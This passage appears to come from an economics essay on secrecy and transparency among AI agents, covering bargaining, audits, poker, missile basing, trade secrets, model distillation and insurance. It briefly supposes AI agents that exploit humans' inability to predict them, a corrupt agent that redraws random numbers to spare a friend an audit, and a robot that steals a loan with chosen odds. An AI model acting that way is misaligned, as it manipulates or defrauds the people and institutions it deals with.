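The agents' instructions probably matter too. In the trade game, agents were told that equal gains were not an objective, which discourages the most obvious way to agree on a split. Agents whose clients care about fairness, or expect to deal with each other again, might lose fewer trades. The games were also short and controlled, every agent knew exactly what each outcome was worth to it, and the models ran at a low reasoning setting. The reported margins of error account for differences between markets, but not for the chance that the same model would act differently if it played the same market again.

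Full information in these experiments also fell short of full transparency, because the agents could see one another's values but not one another's plans. A seller who could see that the buyer was about to bid 30 would ask for 30 rather than lose the sale. If plans were visible, each side would therefore have a reason to commit first, the buyer to a low bid and the seller to a high price.

### When only one side can read

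Erdogan and colleagues give the example of a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000 if necessary. The buyer's agent needs both figures, because without the second it might walk away from a good deal at $700. But a seller who reads the second figure can ask for $990 and wait, since she knows that the agent has permission to pay it.

Knowing the buyer's limit helps a seller little if she cannot name a price. In two-message bargaining where the seller moved first, sellers on all ten models gained more when they alone knew both limits than when both sides had coarse information. When the buyer moved first, the same advantage left sellers no better off on nine of the models, because they could only accept or reject the offer. In shops, the seller usually names the price, so mostly buyers have to worry about the other side knowing their limit.

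How much buyers lose depends on how precisely the seller can read their limits. In a simple example, buyers' limits are spread evenly between $0 and $100, the item costs the seller nothing, and she sets whatever prices earn her the most.

| What the seller can see | Prices she sets | Her average revenue per buyer | Buyers' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50 for everyone | $25.00 | $12.50 |
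| Whether a buyer's limit is above $50 | $25 or $50 | $31.25 | $15.63 |
| Which quarter of the range it is in | $12.50, $25, $50 or $75 | $39.06 | $10.16 |
| The exact limit | Each buyer's limit | $50.00 | $0 |

Buyers as a group benefit when a seller can roughly estimate their limits. Those with low limits get a discount, which brings some of them into the market, and everyone else pays the same as before. A more accurate estimate lets the seller charge buyers with the highest limits more, and a perfect one lets it charge every buyer their full limit, which leaves them no gain from the trade.

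Dubé and Misra (2023), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, found gains and losses of this kind in practice. They used a pricing experiment at the recruitment site ZipRecruiter to work out individual prices for its business customers. Compared with the best single price, personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% and reduced customers' total gain, but more than 60% of customers were better off because their price went down. The site was estimating what customers would pay from limited data. An agent that could read the exact figure in a customer's instructions would be closer to the bottom row of the table, where nobody gets a bargain.

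### Bad deals that nobody notices

One side can also have an advantage because its agent bargains better. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Each participant had $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted and what they would pay. The agents then made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting anyone.

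Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs some people got a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once the analysis accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set.

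The people with weaker agents did not notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. A person who sees only the final price cannot know what a better agent would have obtained. The buyer with the $1,000 limit would be in the same position, because a price of $990 is within the instructions and the buyer could not tell from it that the seller had read them.

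The participants were colleagues trading small items, and they had little reason to check for a bad deal. The agents could not read one another's instructions, but some revealed their own limits. One announced in its first post that it had up to $100 for a bike, then paid $65. Since everyone had a budget of $100, the seller may have learned little from this.

A second experiment suggests that agents often know too little about their own clients. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees at six offices sent agents to exchange books for them after a five-minute chat about what they liked to read. When the agents ranked pairs of books, they agreed with their clients 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about their clients. The obvious remedy is to tell each agent more about its client,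 but other agents could then read that information too.

Keeping a limit out of an agent's instructions may not be enough to hide it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), the economist Markus Brunnermeier describes a problem he calls asymmetric understanding, in which one party can reliably predict how the other will respond, while the second systematically misreads the first. This differs from ordinary asymmetric information, where one party knows a fact that the other does not, but both think about the situation in similar terms. AI agents learn about people from an enormous written record, whereas people may be unable to translate an agent's learned way of deciding into concepts they can use.

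Brunnermeier's main example is a central bank. Its speeches, minutes and past decisions are training data, so trading agents can learn when it is likely to rescue a market. They might then take positions that leave the bank little choice but to intervene, in ways it would recognise only afterwards. Similarly, an agent could use a record of a buyer's past purchases to estimate the highest price they would pay, without seeing any instructions.

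Brunnermeier presents this as a speculative scenario to prepare for, and expects the benefits of AI in finance to outweigh such risks. *Project Deal* does not show that it has happened, since Opus may have got better prices through ordinary haggling skill. The advantage can also be temporary. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a mistake until they worked out its purpose. Brunnermeier proposes separate markets for cases where people cannot catch up in time. People could trade there on their own terms, but would have fewer people to trade with.

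## Poker, audits and other plans that must stay unpredictable

A buyer's limit exists before the bargaining starts, but a goalkeeper facing a penalty or a tax office choosing which returns to audit has to hide a decision about what to do next. One way to hide it is to use a mixed strategy, which means choosing between actions at random with fixed probabilities.

Knowing those probabilities is different from knowing the draw, the action that chance has picked this time. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) imagine a robot that uses an internal random number generator to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. An opponent gains nothing by learning only the probabilities, but wins every time if they can predict the generator.

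### Auditing a quarter of tax returns

Suppose a taxpayer gains 100 by cheating if the tax office doesn't audit the return, and loses 300 if it does. If the office audits a share p of returns at random, the average gain from cheating is

100(1 − p) − 300p = 100 − 400p,

which is negative once p is above a quarter. With 1,000 taxpayers who care only about their average gain, 260 audits deter everyone, even if they all know the rate.

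If the taxpayers can read the list before they file, the 740 people who are not on it will cheat. Each extra audit deters only one more person, so the office must audit all 1,000 returns to deter everyone. Heavier penalties don't help either, because the people who are not on the list know they won't be audited. With a secret list, raising the loss from 300 to 900 would cut the necessary audit rate from a quarter to a tenth.

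A partial leak can do much of the same damage. If taxpayers learn that the office never audits people below a certain income, the 500 who fall below it, half of the total, will cheat even though the office still audits 26% of all returns. To deter every taxpayer, the office must keep each one's risk of an audit above a quarter, given everything that taxpayer knows.

### Bluffing with a third of all bets

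In a simple poker example, two players compete for a pot of 100. One of them, the bettor, holds the winning hand half the time and may bet 100. The opponent knows these odds but not the hand. After a bet, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the 100, and then the stronger hand takes everything. If the bettor doesn't bet, the stronger hand takes the pot.

Suppose the bettor bets with every winning hand and half of the losing ones, so that a third of all bets are bluffs. An opponent who calls risks 100 to win 200, the pot plus the bet, and gains on average

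1/3 × 200 − 2/3 × 100 = 0.

Folding also gains nothing, so the opponent cannot profit from knowing the bluffing rate. If the opponent always folds, the bettor wins 100 three-quarters of the time, for an average of 75. If the opponent always calls, the bettor wins 200 half the time and loses 100 a quarter of the time, which also averages 75.

| How the bettor plays | What the opponent knows | Opponent's best reply | Bettor's average gain |
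|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | The bluffing rate | Fold to every bet | 50 |
| Bluffs with half of losing hands | The bluffing rate | Fold or call | 75 |
| Bluffs with every losing hand | The bluffing rate | Call every bet | 50 |
| Never bluffs, because the cards are face up | The hand | Fold to every bet | 50 |
| Bluffs with half of losing hands, unaware that the opponent can see them | The hand | Call only the bluffs | 25 |

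The bettor loses 25 by showing the hands, and 50 if the opponent reads them without the bettor knowing. Only a bettor who bluffs too much or too little has a reason to hide how often they bluff. A poker bluff puts money at risk, unlike a negotiator's false claim about a price limit, so the bettor cannot afford to bluff with every bad hand.

### Why an inspector may announce the odds

A poker player who bluffs at the right rate can publish that rate without harm. A tax office can even gain by publishing its audit rate, if it can commit to carrying out the audits.

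Suppose an audit costs the tax office 20 and recovers 100 in unpaid tax from anyone who cheated. Without a binding promise, the office has no reason to audit if everyone is honest, but if it doesn't audit, taxpayers have no reason to be honest. The situation is stable when the office audits a quarter of returns and a fifth of taxpayers cheat, because an audit then recovers, on average, exactly what it costs. The office loses an average of 20 per return, in audit costs or unpaid tax. If it commits to auditing 26% of returns and taxpayers believe it, nobody cheats and the office spends an average of only 5.20 per return.

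Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used this model since 2007 to plan patrols. According to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), a system called ARMOR randomizes the checkpoints on roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols inside the terminals. Similar systems schedule US air marshals and Coast Guard patrols. The model assumes that attackers can watch the patrols and work out how often police visit each place.

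The patrols should cover some terminals more often than others. Suppose one patrol has to cover two terminals, and an attacker would gain 30 from hitting the large one or 10 from hitting the small one, but nothing if the patrol is there. If the police toss a coin to choose a terminal, an attack on the large one gains 15 on average. If they spend three-quarters of their time at the large terminal, an attack on either gains 7.5. An attacker who has to spend 10 on the attack and knows these odds would then stay away, but one who wrongly thinks the police toss a coin would attack the large terminal. The police therefore have a reason to publish the odds.

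Some attackers may not observe the patrols, for example because the officers are undercover. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) examines whether the police should plan differently for such attackers. In the two-terminal example they don't need to, because the three-quarters split is also the best protection against an attacker who hasn't seen the patrols but correctly works out what the police would do.

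*AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that police seized significantly more guns and drugs at the airport after they started using ARMOR, and that they kept using it for another ten years. The seizures are encouraging but indirect evidence, because attacks are too rare for anyone to count how many the patrols prevented.

### How well people and AI models randomize

Penalty kicks are a good test of whether people can randomize, because kicker and goalkeeper have to choose almost simultaneously and both have a lot at stake. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Data*, a set of course slides, give these scoring rates from 1,417 professional penalties:

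| | Goalkeeper goes left | Goalkeeper goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Kicker shoots left** | 58% | 95% |
| **Kicker shoots right** | 93% | 70% |

These figures imply that the kicker should shoot left about 38% of the time and the goalkeeper should go left about 42% of the time. Neither can then do better by favouring one side, and the kicker scores about 80% of the time. If the goalkeeper could foresee every kick, the kicker would do best to shoot right every time and would score 70% of the time.

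*Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) found that players were about equally successful whichever side they chose, as minimax theory predicts. Their choices also showed no pattern from one penalty kick to the next. *Further Field Evidence for Minimax Play* (2018) likewise found equal payoffs and could not reject the hypothesis that players chose at random.

Most people are worse than professional footballers at randomizing their choices. Foster (2026) notes in *Do Language Models Mix?* that groups of laboratory subjects often come close to the right proportions, while individuals do not. Foster tested six language models on a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match. The first player should choose each option half the time, even when the prize for matching on one of them rises, because any other mix would let the opponent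 profit. But when that prize was eight times the base amount, models that reasoned before answering chose the option with the large prize at least 95% of the time. In an earlier experiment with the same relative payoffs, 96% of people chose that option.

The models had trouble even when Foster told them what probabilities to use. For instance, when asked to pick one letter with a probability of two-thirds and another with a probability of one-third, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always picked the more likely letter. Models behaved differently when shown their past choices. When Gemma 4 had to choose evenly between two letters ten times in a row, it picked each letter exactly five times in every one of the 48 sequences. Fair coin tosses would split evenly in only about 12 of them.

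A random-number tool largely solved this problem, but the models did not always use it in the game. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when the payoffs were symmetric but in only 7% when its own prize was larger. Even with the tool available, an opponent who had studied past choices could earn about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. The other two, Haiku and GPT-6 Luna, used the tool often enough that Foster found no clear way to exploit them.

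*Failure to Mix* (2025) also found that models could work out the right mixed strategy but failed to carry it out. As with sealed bids, a rival might therefore predict an agent's choices by studying other copies of the same model.

### Missiles that an enemy cannot find

Nuclear deterrence often relies on hidden positions. A country can let its enemies know how many missile submarines it has, as long as they cannot find every submarine. Any that survived an attack could retaliate, so an enemy has good reason not to attack.

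The Carter administration wanted to do something similar on land with the MX missile. DSIAC's *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM*, a history from a US defence information centre, describes a plan to move 200 missiles at random among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. If each warhead could destroy one shelter, an attacker with 2,000 warheads who didn't know the missiles' positions would destroy about 87 of them on average, leaving 113. An attacker who knew the positions could destroy all 200 with 200 warheads.

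The Air Force called this secrecy "preservation of location uncertainty". Its design for the shelters, which the United States never built, included view ports to help verify an arms treaty. The Soviet Union could have checked the number of missiles without learning where they were. In *The MX Weapon System* (1981), GAO, Congress's auditor, said the ports were probably unnecessary. It put the cost of the whole system at about $34 billion in 1978 dollars and warned that without a treaty the Soviets could build enough warheads to overwhelm the system.

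Moving missiles does not protect them if they keep returning to places the enemy knows. Hobson compared ways to base land missiles and found that mobile ones were stable when spread randomly over large areas but not when bunched at known garrisons. As few as one to three submarines could threaten a garrisoned force of 500 warheads with little warning.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) that better sensors could make hiding harder. American forces struggled to find mobile Iraqi missiles in 1991, but they now have better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process the data much faster. Lieber and Press also write that the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during parts of the Cold War, so the sea has not always been a safe hiding place.

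Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, is more confident about submarines. Sanchez examines quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and concludes that only AI analysis of passive sonar, which listens for sounds without sending any out, would improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez therefore considers a serious threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. David Stupples, cited in Asia Times, expects more from AI that combines data from many sensors. But Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) also concludes that physics keeps the seas far from transparent for now. Bruce Jones of Brookings explains in O'Connor (2026), *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, that underwater drones are limited in how far and how fast they can communicate. Those limits would make it harder for a searching drone to report what it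 found.

An attacker also has to find nearly every submarine at about the same time. If it has a 90% chance of finding each of ten submarines, and the searches are independent, its chance of finding all ten is only 35%. But the searches may not be independent, because a sensor good enough to reveal one submarine might reveal them all.

Letting Ann and Ben see each other's values repaired the harm of a one-sided leak in their auction, but mutual visibility could make nuclear deterrence less stable. If two countries could each locate all of the other's missiles, whichever struck first could disarm the other, so both would have a reason to strike early. Even if they could read each other's plans, they might still fear an attack, since plans can change.

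### Randomness that readers of the code cannot foresee

Programs often produce random-looking numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. If a tax office's agent stores its seed in its code, anyone who can read the code can run the formula and work out the audit list. Taxpayers then know who will be audited, not just the probability of an audit, and anyone not on the list can cheat without risking an audit.

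The draw therefore has to come from outside the program, for example from physical noise or a public lottery, after the agent has fixed its plan. If the agent could change its plan after seeing the number, the published odds would be unreliable. A corrupt agent that could reject one draw and take another would cut a friend's risk of an audit from 26% to less than 7%. Commit-and-reveal schemes can ensure that the agent fixes its plan before the draw.

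Audits could then still work under full transparency, because the office doesn't need to know whom it will audit until the returns are in. Taxpayers could read its whole plan and learn only that their risk was 26%. Airport patrols are harder to protect, since officers have to be somewhere, and an attacker who can read their current orders may have time to act on them. Submarines have to stay hidden for months after choosing a position. An outside draw also cannot help a poker player whose memory is open to the opponent, because the opponent can see the player's cards.

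Kovařík and colleagues give another case in which unpredictability protects cooperation. Bob will work with Alice only if he can keep his profits in a password-protected account. If she can predict the password, he refuses to work with her. If she can see only the probabilities he uses to generate it, a random password keeps the money safe, as long as she cannot later read it from wherever he stores it.

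But an unpredictable agent can be harder to trust. In another of their examples, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot. If the robot cooperates, she and Bob each gain $20,000. If it steals the money, she loses $100,000 and he gains it. If Alice could foresee the robot's choice, she could refuse to lend whenever it was going to steal. If she can see only the probability that it will steal, Bob can set that probability to one in six. Her average gain from lending is then zero, while his rises from $20,000 to about $33,000. Inspecting the robot costs money and would gain her nothing, so the only stable outcome is that she refuses to lend. Kovařík and colleagues show that the option of a safer but less profitable arrangement can restore some cooperation. A lender might also insist on a robot with no access to outside randomness.

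## Trade secrets: knowledge that is valuable because rivals lack it

A tax office needs to hide its audit list only until the returns are in, but a company may want to hide a manufacturing process for decades. In 1949 the American firm Harshaw Chemical began research on synthetic crystals that detect radiation. At first it could grow only crystals less than two inches wide. By 1966 it had spent more than $1 million and could grow a 17-inch crystal, which nobody had done before. Some of its employees later left and formed or joined a competitor, Bicron, which started in August 1969 and had grown its own 17-inch crystal by April 1970.

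Bicron did in eight months what had taken Harshaw 17 years. The employees had signed agreements not to disclose Harshaw's secrets, and a trial court ordered them to stop using 20 of the 40 secrets Harshaw claimed. The US Supreme Court restored that order in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974). WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, publishes the judgment in its collection of court decisions.

### What the law protects

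The United States Code's *Definitions* (2021) and the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* define a trade secret in nearly the same way. Information qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- People who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot easily obtain it by proper means.
- It is valuable because they do not know it.
- Its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

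A technique that every crystal manufacturer knows is not a trade secret, even if the public has never heard of it. Customer lists and chemical formulas can both qualify. The European definition excludes the skills employees gain in their normal work, so a chemist who changes jobs can keep using them.

Both laws forbid certain ways of getting the knowledge, such as theft or breaking a promise of confidence, but neither gives the owner an exclusive right to it. A competitor may still discover the same thing independently, or reverse engineer it by buying the product and working out how the owner made it. The directive permits this to encourage innovation and competition. A ban on independent discovery and reverse engineering would give the owner something close to a patent that never expired and required no disclosure.

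A patent gives an exclusive right, but the inventor has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. The Supreme Court compared patent law to a barrier and trade secret law to a sieve.

| | Trade secret | Patent |
|---|---|---|
| What it can cover | Any valuable business information | Inventions that are new, useful and not obvious |
| What the inventor must publish | Nothing | A full description |
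| How long it lasts | Until others learn the secret | A fixed term, which was 17 years in 1974 |
| Someone who discovers the same thing independently | May use it | Needs permission |
| Someone who works it out from the product | May use it | Needs permission |

The court thought that inventors who could get a patent would almost always choose one, because secrets leak. Justice Marshall agreed with the outcome but doubted this argument. A company that uses an invention itself, instead of licensing it, may prefer trade secret protection because it can last forever.

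### Research that pays only if rivals are late

According to the usual defence of trade secrets, a firm will pay for research only if it expects to earn the money back. It cannot do so if rivals use the results immediately, because they can charge less without having paid for the research. Secrecy delays rivals more effectively than anything else does. If all of this is true, firms would do less research without secrecy.

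Suppose a process costs $1 million to develop and earns the firm an extra $400,000 a year until rivals copy it. If the secret lasts five years, the firm makes a net gain of $1 million. If it lasts only one, the firm loses $600,000. The firm needs the delay, whatever causes it. If rivals could study the process on the day it went into use but needed three years to build the equipment and train their workers, the firm would still gain $200,000. The weak point in the argument for secrecy is therefore the claim that nothing else delays rivals as well as secrecy does.

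*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) tested that claim with a 1994 survey of managers of American industrial research laboratories. The 1,478 respondents estimated the share of their recent inventions for which each form of protection had worked. For new products, secrecy and lead time (a head start over competitors) each worked for just over half, and patents came last among the main methods. For new manufacturing processes, secrecy was clearly the most effective, since outsiders seldom see inside a factory.

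Makers of cars, steel, computers and communications equipment relied mainly on lead time to protect new products. Across industries, lead time was more closely associated with strong manufacturing and sales operations than with secrecy. This suggests that many firms could keep some advantage even if rivals saw how their products worked. But a head start often depends on hiding a product until its launch. In the earlier example, if rivals could read the firm's plans two years before the process went into use, the firm's lead would shrink from three years to one, and the research would lose money after all.

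The survey counted inventions without weighting them by value, and patents that protect only one invention in ten may protect most of a firm's profits. Patents worked for more than half of new products in drugs and medical equipment. The ranking also varies by country. Japanese managers asked the same questions at about the same time rated secrecy the least effective of the main methods and patents among the most effective.

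Still, the American answers partly support Marshall. When asked about the latest invention they had chosen not to patent, 24% of respondents said their main reason was the information they would have to disclose. One chemical company executive asked, "Will a patent teach our competitors and give the shop away?"

Moser (2015), in *Determinants of Creativity and Innovation*, used the catalogues of two world fairs to study nearly 20,000 inventions. Patents seem to have affected what people invented more than how much they invented. Switzerland had no patent system in 1851, yet it sent twice as many exhibits per head to London as other European countries and won more than its share of prizes. Inventors in countries without patent laws concentrated on scientific instruments, food processing and chemicals, which were difficult to reverse-engineer.

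Chemists later lost much of this protection. Fewer than 5% of British chemical exhibits in 1851 had patents, but advances such as the periodic table made chemical secrets easier to uncover, and chemists turned to patents. This closely parallels what might happen if rivals could read a firm's agents. The chemical industry kept its inventors, but it had patents to replace secrecy.

Trade secret law can also reduce firms' need for concealment. The majority in *Kewanee* reasoned that without it, companies would divide knowledge among more employees, spend more on security and pay for the loyalty of the few people who knew the whole secret. They would also hesitate to license a process to a manufacturer they could not sue. Small companies would be at a particular disadvantage because they could least afford these precautions.

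### Selling an idea that nobody has seen

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow described a problem for inventors who want to sell an idea. Buyers cannot judge the idea without seeing it, but once they have seen it they no longer need to pay for it.

Suppose an idea is equally likely to be worth 100 to a buyer or nothing, and only the seller knows which. A buyer who cannot inspect it will offer at most 50. A seller with a good idea will refuse that offer if she could earn 60 by developing the idea alone. Buyers who realise this know that only worthless ideas are for sale, so they offer nothing. The good idea then earns 60 instead of 100.

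| How the buyer judges the idea | If it is worth 100 | If it is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Offers 50 without seeing it | The seller refuses and earns 60 alone | The seller accepts and the buyer loses 50 |
| Inspects it first and can then use it freely | The buyer gains 100 and the seller gets nothing | No deal |
| Sends an agent that forgets it if there is no deal | The seller gets 80 and the buyer gains 20 | No deal |

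A refund would not solve the problem, because a buyer could claim that a good idea was worthless, get the money back and use the idea anyway. A confidentiality agreement helps only if the seller can detect a breach and prove it in court. Signing one is also risky for buyers, who may face a lawsuit over something they were already developing.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 1,600 start-ups which found that many investment relationships never form because founders fear imitation. It proposes that each side send an AI agent into a secure enclave, which hides everything inside it from both parties. The seller's agent shows the idea to the buyer's agent, and the two bargain over a price. If both accept, the enclave releases the idea and the payment together. Otherwise it deletes everything, including the buyer's agent's memory of the idea, whereas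 a human buyer could not forget the idea on request.

In their model, the agents divide the extra gain from a deal equally. If the seller could earn a fraction α of the idea's value alone, the price is

(1 + α)/2 × value.

In the example α is 0.6, so the seller receives 80, which is her original 60 plus half of the additional 40.

The model assumes that the agents serve their clients faithfully and can tell what the idea is worth. Stephenson and colleagues then allow for mistakes. The buyer can limit what its agent may spend, and the seller's agent can reject a price that is too low. In one of their examples, the best possible idea is worth 100 and the seller should receive 60% of an idea's value. Without a spending limit, the buyer expects to lose money once random payment errors exceed 40, but a limit lets the buyer tolerate errors of up to 60. Mistakes that grew with the invention's complexity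 might do more damage.

The hardware can fail too. If the idea is split among enclaves from different providers, several providers would have to collude to steal it. Suppose three would have to share a secret worth $30 million, with an even chance of being caught and getting nothing. Each could expect to gain $5 million from the theft, so deterring them would take a penalty of at least $10 million each if caught. When an idea is too valuable to protect fully, the seller in the model reveals only part of it, which works only if that part is useful without the rest.

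Judging an idea may be harder than hiding it. An agent could run software inside the enclave, but it could not find out there whether a new drug works in patients. The agents also need good reason to trust the enclave. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) studies this setting, and its instructions for the seller's agent describe the enclave as tamper-proof. An agent with only this description would be relying on a claim it had not verified.

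Cryptography could let a seller prove one fact about an invention without revealing the rest, but that fact may not tell the buyer enough. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift, is given proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds using little fuel, and receives an elephant. Even a relevant proof may reveal too much. During the Second World War, simply learning that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends.

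### What secrecy costs other inventors

Secrecy prevents other people from building on an invention and may lead them to spend years rediscovering it. The Supreme Court thought this harm was small, because several people often make the same discovery at about the same time. But in those cases, some of them are duplicating work they could have avoided.

A 1999 American law required the government to publish patent applications 18 months after filing instead of waiting until it granted the patent. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) compared the affected patents with matching European ones that the law did not cover. After the change, later patents cited the American ones more often and sooner. Very similar patents overlapped less, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, both of which suggest less duplicated research. A working-paper version also found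 that firms' research spending rose by 4% for each standard deviation of extra time their patents typically took to be granted.

Publication can also help inventors find buyers. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* reports that biomedical licensing deals came roughly 10 months sooner after the same law. A pending patent gives inventors some protection when they show an idea to a buyer, so it partly solves Arrow's problem.

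During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. Gross (2023) found that these orders restricted commercial use and slowed later invention, and that the affected firms moved their patenting into other fields until at least 1960. The orders also withheld patent rights, so secrecy may not have caused all of the harm.

Disclosure may also spread invention geographically. *Do Patents Weaken the Localization of Innovations?* (Moser, 2011) used American exhibits from four world fairs and found that innovation became less geographically concentrated after chemists began to patent more. This evidence is a good reason to publish inventions that patents protect, but it does not show that firms would keep paying for research if they had to publish the results without that protection.

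### Copying a model from its answers

An AI company can keep a model's parameters and training methods secret and still lose much of their value. A rival can send the model many questions and train its own model to imitate the answers, a technique called distillation. The rival never sees the original parameters, but its model may acquire some of the same abilities at a much lower cost. Abilities that the questions do not draw out may be harder to copy.

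Distillation resembles reverse engineering, because the rival learns by testing what a product does. The European Union directive generally permits such testing but lets contracts forbid it, within limits set by other laws. A company could therefore ban distillation in its terms of use, though it would still have to detect violations. The United States Code permits reverse engineering but treats misrepresentation as improper, which could matter if a rival lied about its identity to gain access. Courts might also have to decide whether answers a company sells to the public can reveal a trade secret.

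The incentive argument applies here too, because a developer has less time to recover the cost of training a model if rivals can copy its abilities soon after release. The developer could limit how many questions the model answers or keep its best model for internal use, but either choice would give up some revenue. The 2016 European directive describes a similar problem in some industries that had traditionally relied on secrecy, where competitors could easily reverse-engineer products.

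It is hard to know how much protection trade secrets should have. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that economists have analyzed the costs and benefits of patents and copyright in detail, but have no equally robust account of trade secrets and confidentiality.

A regulator can test a finished car without seeing everything the manufacturer knows about making it, but Hadfield and Koh argue that evaluating the most advanced AI models also requires access to their data and training procedures, which companies keep secret. Governments already inspect drug factories and demand tax records, because the law tells them what to check. With AI, they may need confidential information before they can decide what the rules should be. Regulators can have a duty to keep this information confidential, so companies could share it with them without revealing it to competitors.

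### Know-how that other agents can read

An AI agent that grows crystals has to know how to grow them. If Harshaw had used such an agent, and every other agent could read what it knew, Bicron would not have needed to hire anyone from Harshaw. Harshaw might also have lost its legal protection, because information that competitors can easily obtain by proper means is not a trade secret. Lawmakers could make unauthorised reading improper, but they would need a way to enforce the ban.

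Full transparency could make patents easier to enforce. Cohen and colleagues explain that patents protect processes less well than products partly because infringement inside a factory is hard to detect. If a patent owner could read a competitor's agents, she could see whether they were using her process, and an innocent competitor could prove they were not. The same check would help enforce confidentiality agreements, so a seller could show a buyer an idea before agreeing on a price, knowing she could find out if the buyer used it without paying.

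Patents would therefore become a better substitute for secrecy just as secrecy stopped working. But they do not cover customer lists or most business plans, so firms would have to rely on confidentiality rules or their head start to protect those. One-sided transparency would be worse, because the side that could read the other's know-how could also hide how it used that knowledge. A small firm might be the exposed side if its agents ran on a larger competitor's computers.

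## Insurance and agreements made before anyone knows who will lose

Learning who will suffer a loss can leave everyone worse off on average, because people will agree to share a loss only while each of them might be the one who suffers it. By contrast, when a firm reads a rival's trade secret, that firm gains something.

Suppose a coin toss will give either Ann or Ben 100 and leave the other with nothing. Both dislike risk, so let each person's satisfaction equal the square root of their income. If they agree beforehand to split the money, each gets 50, for a satisfaction of 7.07. If they don't, each has an even chance of a satisfaction of 10 or 0. The average is 5, which is what a certain income of 25 would give, so both prefer to split.

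If they see the toss before they make the agreement, the winner will refuse to split, and the loser has nothing to offer in return. Seeing the coin early reduces the value of the prospect to each of them from 50 to 25. Blackwell's result that information cannot hurt someone who decides alone does not apply here, because sharing the risk requires both of them to agree.

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that the same thing can happen in a whole market. People who dislike risk and have not yet traded would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal what will happen. Ann and Ben would each pay up to 25. The announcement does no harm once people have traded, which Hirshleifer thought was the more realistic case. Ann and Ben can safely learn the result of the coin toss if they have already signed a binding agreement.

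Hirshleifer also recognised that early news is useful when people can act on it. Suppose Ann and Ben are farmers with crops worth 100 each, and a storm will destroy one farmer's crop. A warning would let the threatened farmer harvest 40 worth of crops before the storm. If the warning comes before they can insure each other, their average satisfaction is 8.16, compared with 7.07 if they share the loss without a warning. If they agree to share the loss first and hear the warning afterwards, each has 70 and a satisfaction of 8.37. If the warning saved less than about 17, they would rather have the insurance than the warning. *The Two Faces of Information* includes both effects in a model of a whole economy and identifies conditions under which public information does harm even when it is free and precise.

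### When only the insured know their risk

If Ben alone could see the coin, he would offer to split only when he had lost. If Ann suspected this, she would take his offer as proof that she had won, and refuse. Insurers have a similar problem, called adverse selection, when customers know their own risk and the insurer does not. George Akerlof described the general mechanism in 1970 using the market for used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars keep them, and the average car on sale gets worse.

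Suppose everyone has 100 and might lose all of it. Half have a 10% chance of the loss and half have a 50% chance. Full cover for everyone would cost 30 each, but people at low risk will pay at most 19. They drop out, and the price rises to 50 for those who remain.

Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that insurers can partly solve this problem by offering a choice of policies. Here they could sell full cover for 50, or cover of only 20 for 2. People at high risk gain nothing by switching to the small policy, so they buy full cover. People at low risk buy the small policy and would like more cover, but a larger policy at the same rate would also attract people at high risk.

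The table gives the certain income that would be as good, for each group, as what it gets.

| What people know before they insure | Low-risk group | High-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Customers know their risk, and insurers sell only full cover | 81 (uninsured) | 50 |
| Customers know their risk, and insurers also sell partial cover | 87 | 50 |
| Insurers know each customer's risk too | 90 | 50 |
| Everyone knows who will suffer the loss | 81 | 25 |

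When insurers learn each customer's risk, people at low risk can buy full cover for 10, and nobody is worse off. The market recovers because the loss is still uncertain. If insurers could also see who would suffer it, they would charge those people the full 100, and nobody else would need cover. Disclosure helps by making both sides equally informed about a risk, but it does harm if it removes the risk they wanted to share.

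Disclosure can also just shift money from people at high risk to people at low risk. If only one person in ten were at high risk, full cover for everyone would cost 14 each, which people at low risk would still pay. Revealing everyone's risk would then cut their price to 10 and raise the price for people at high risk to 50.

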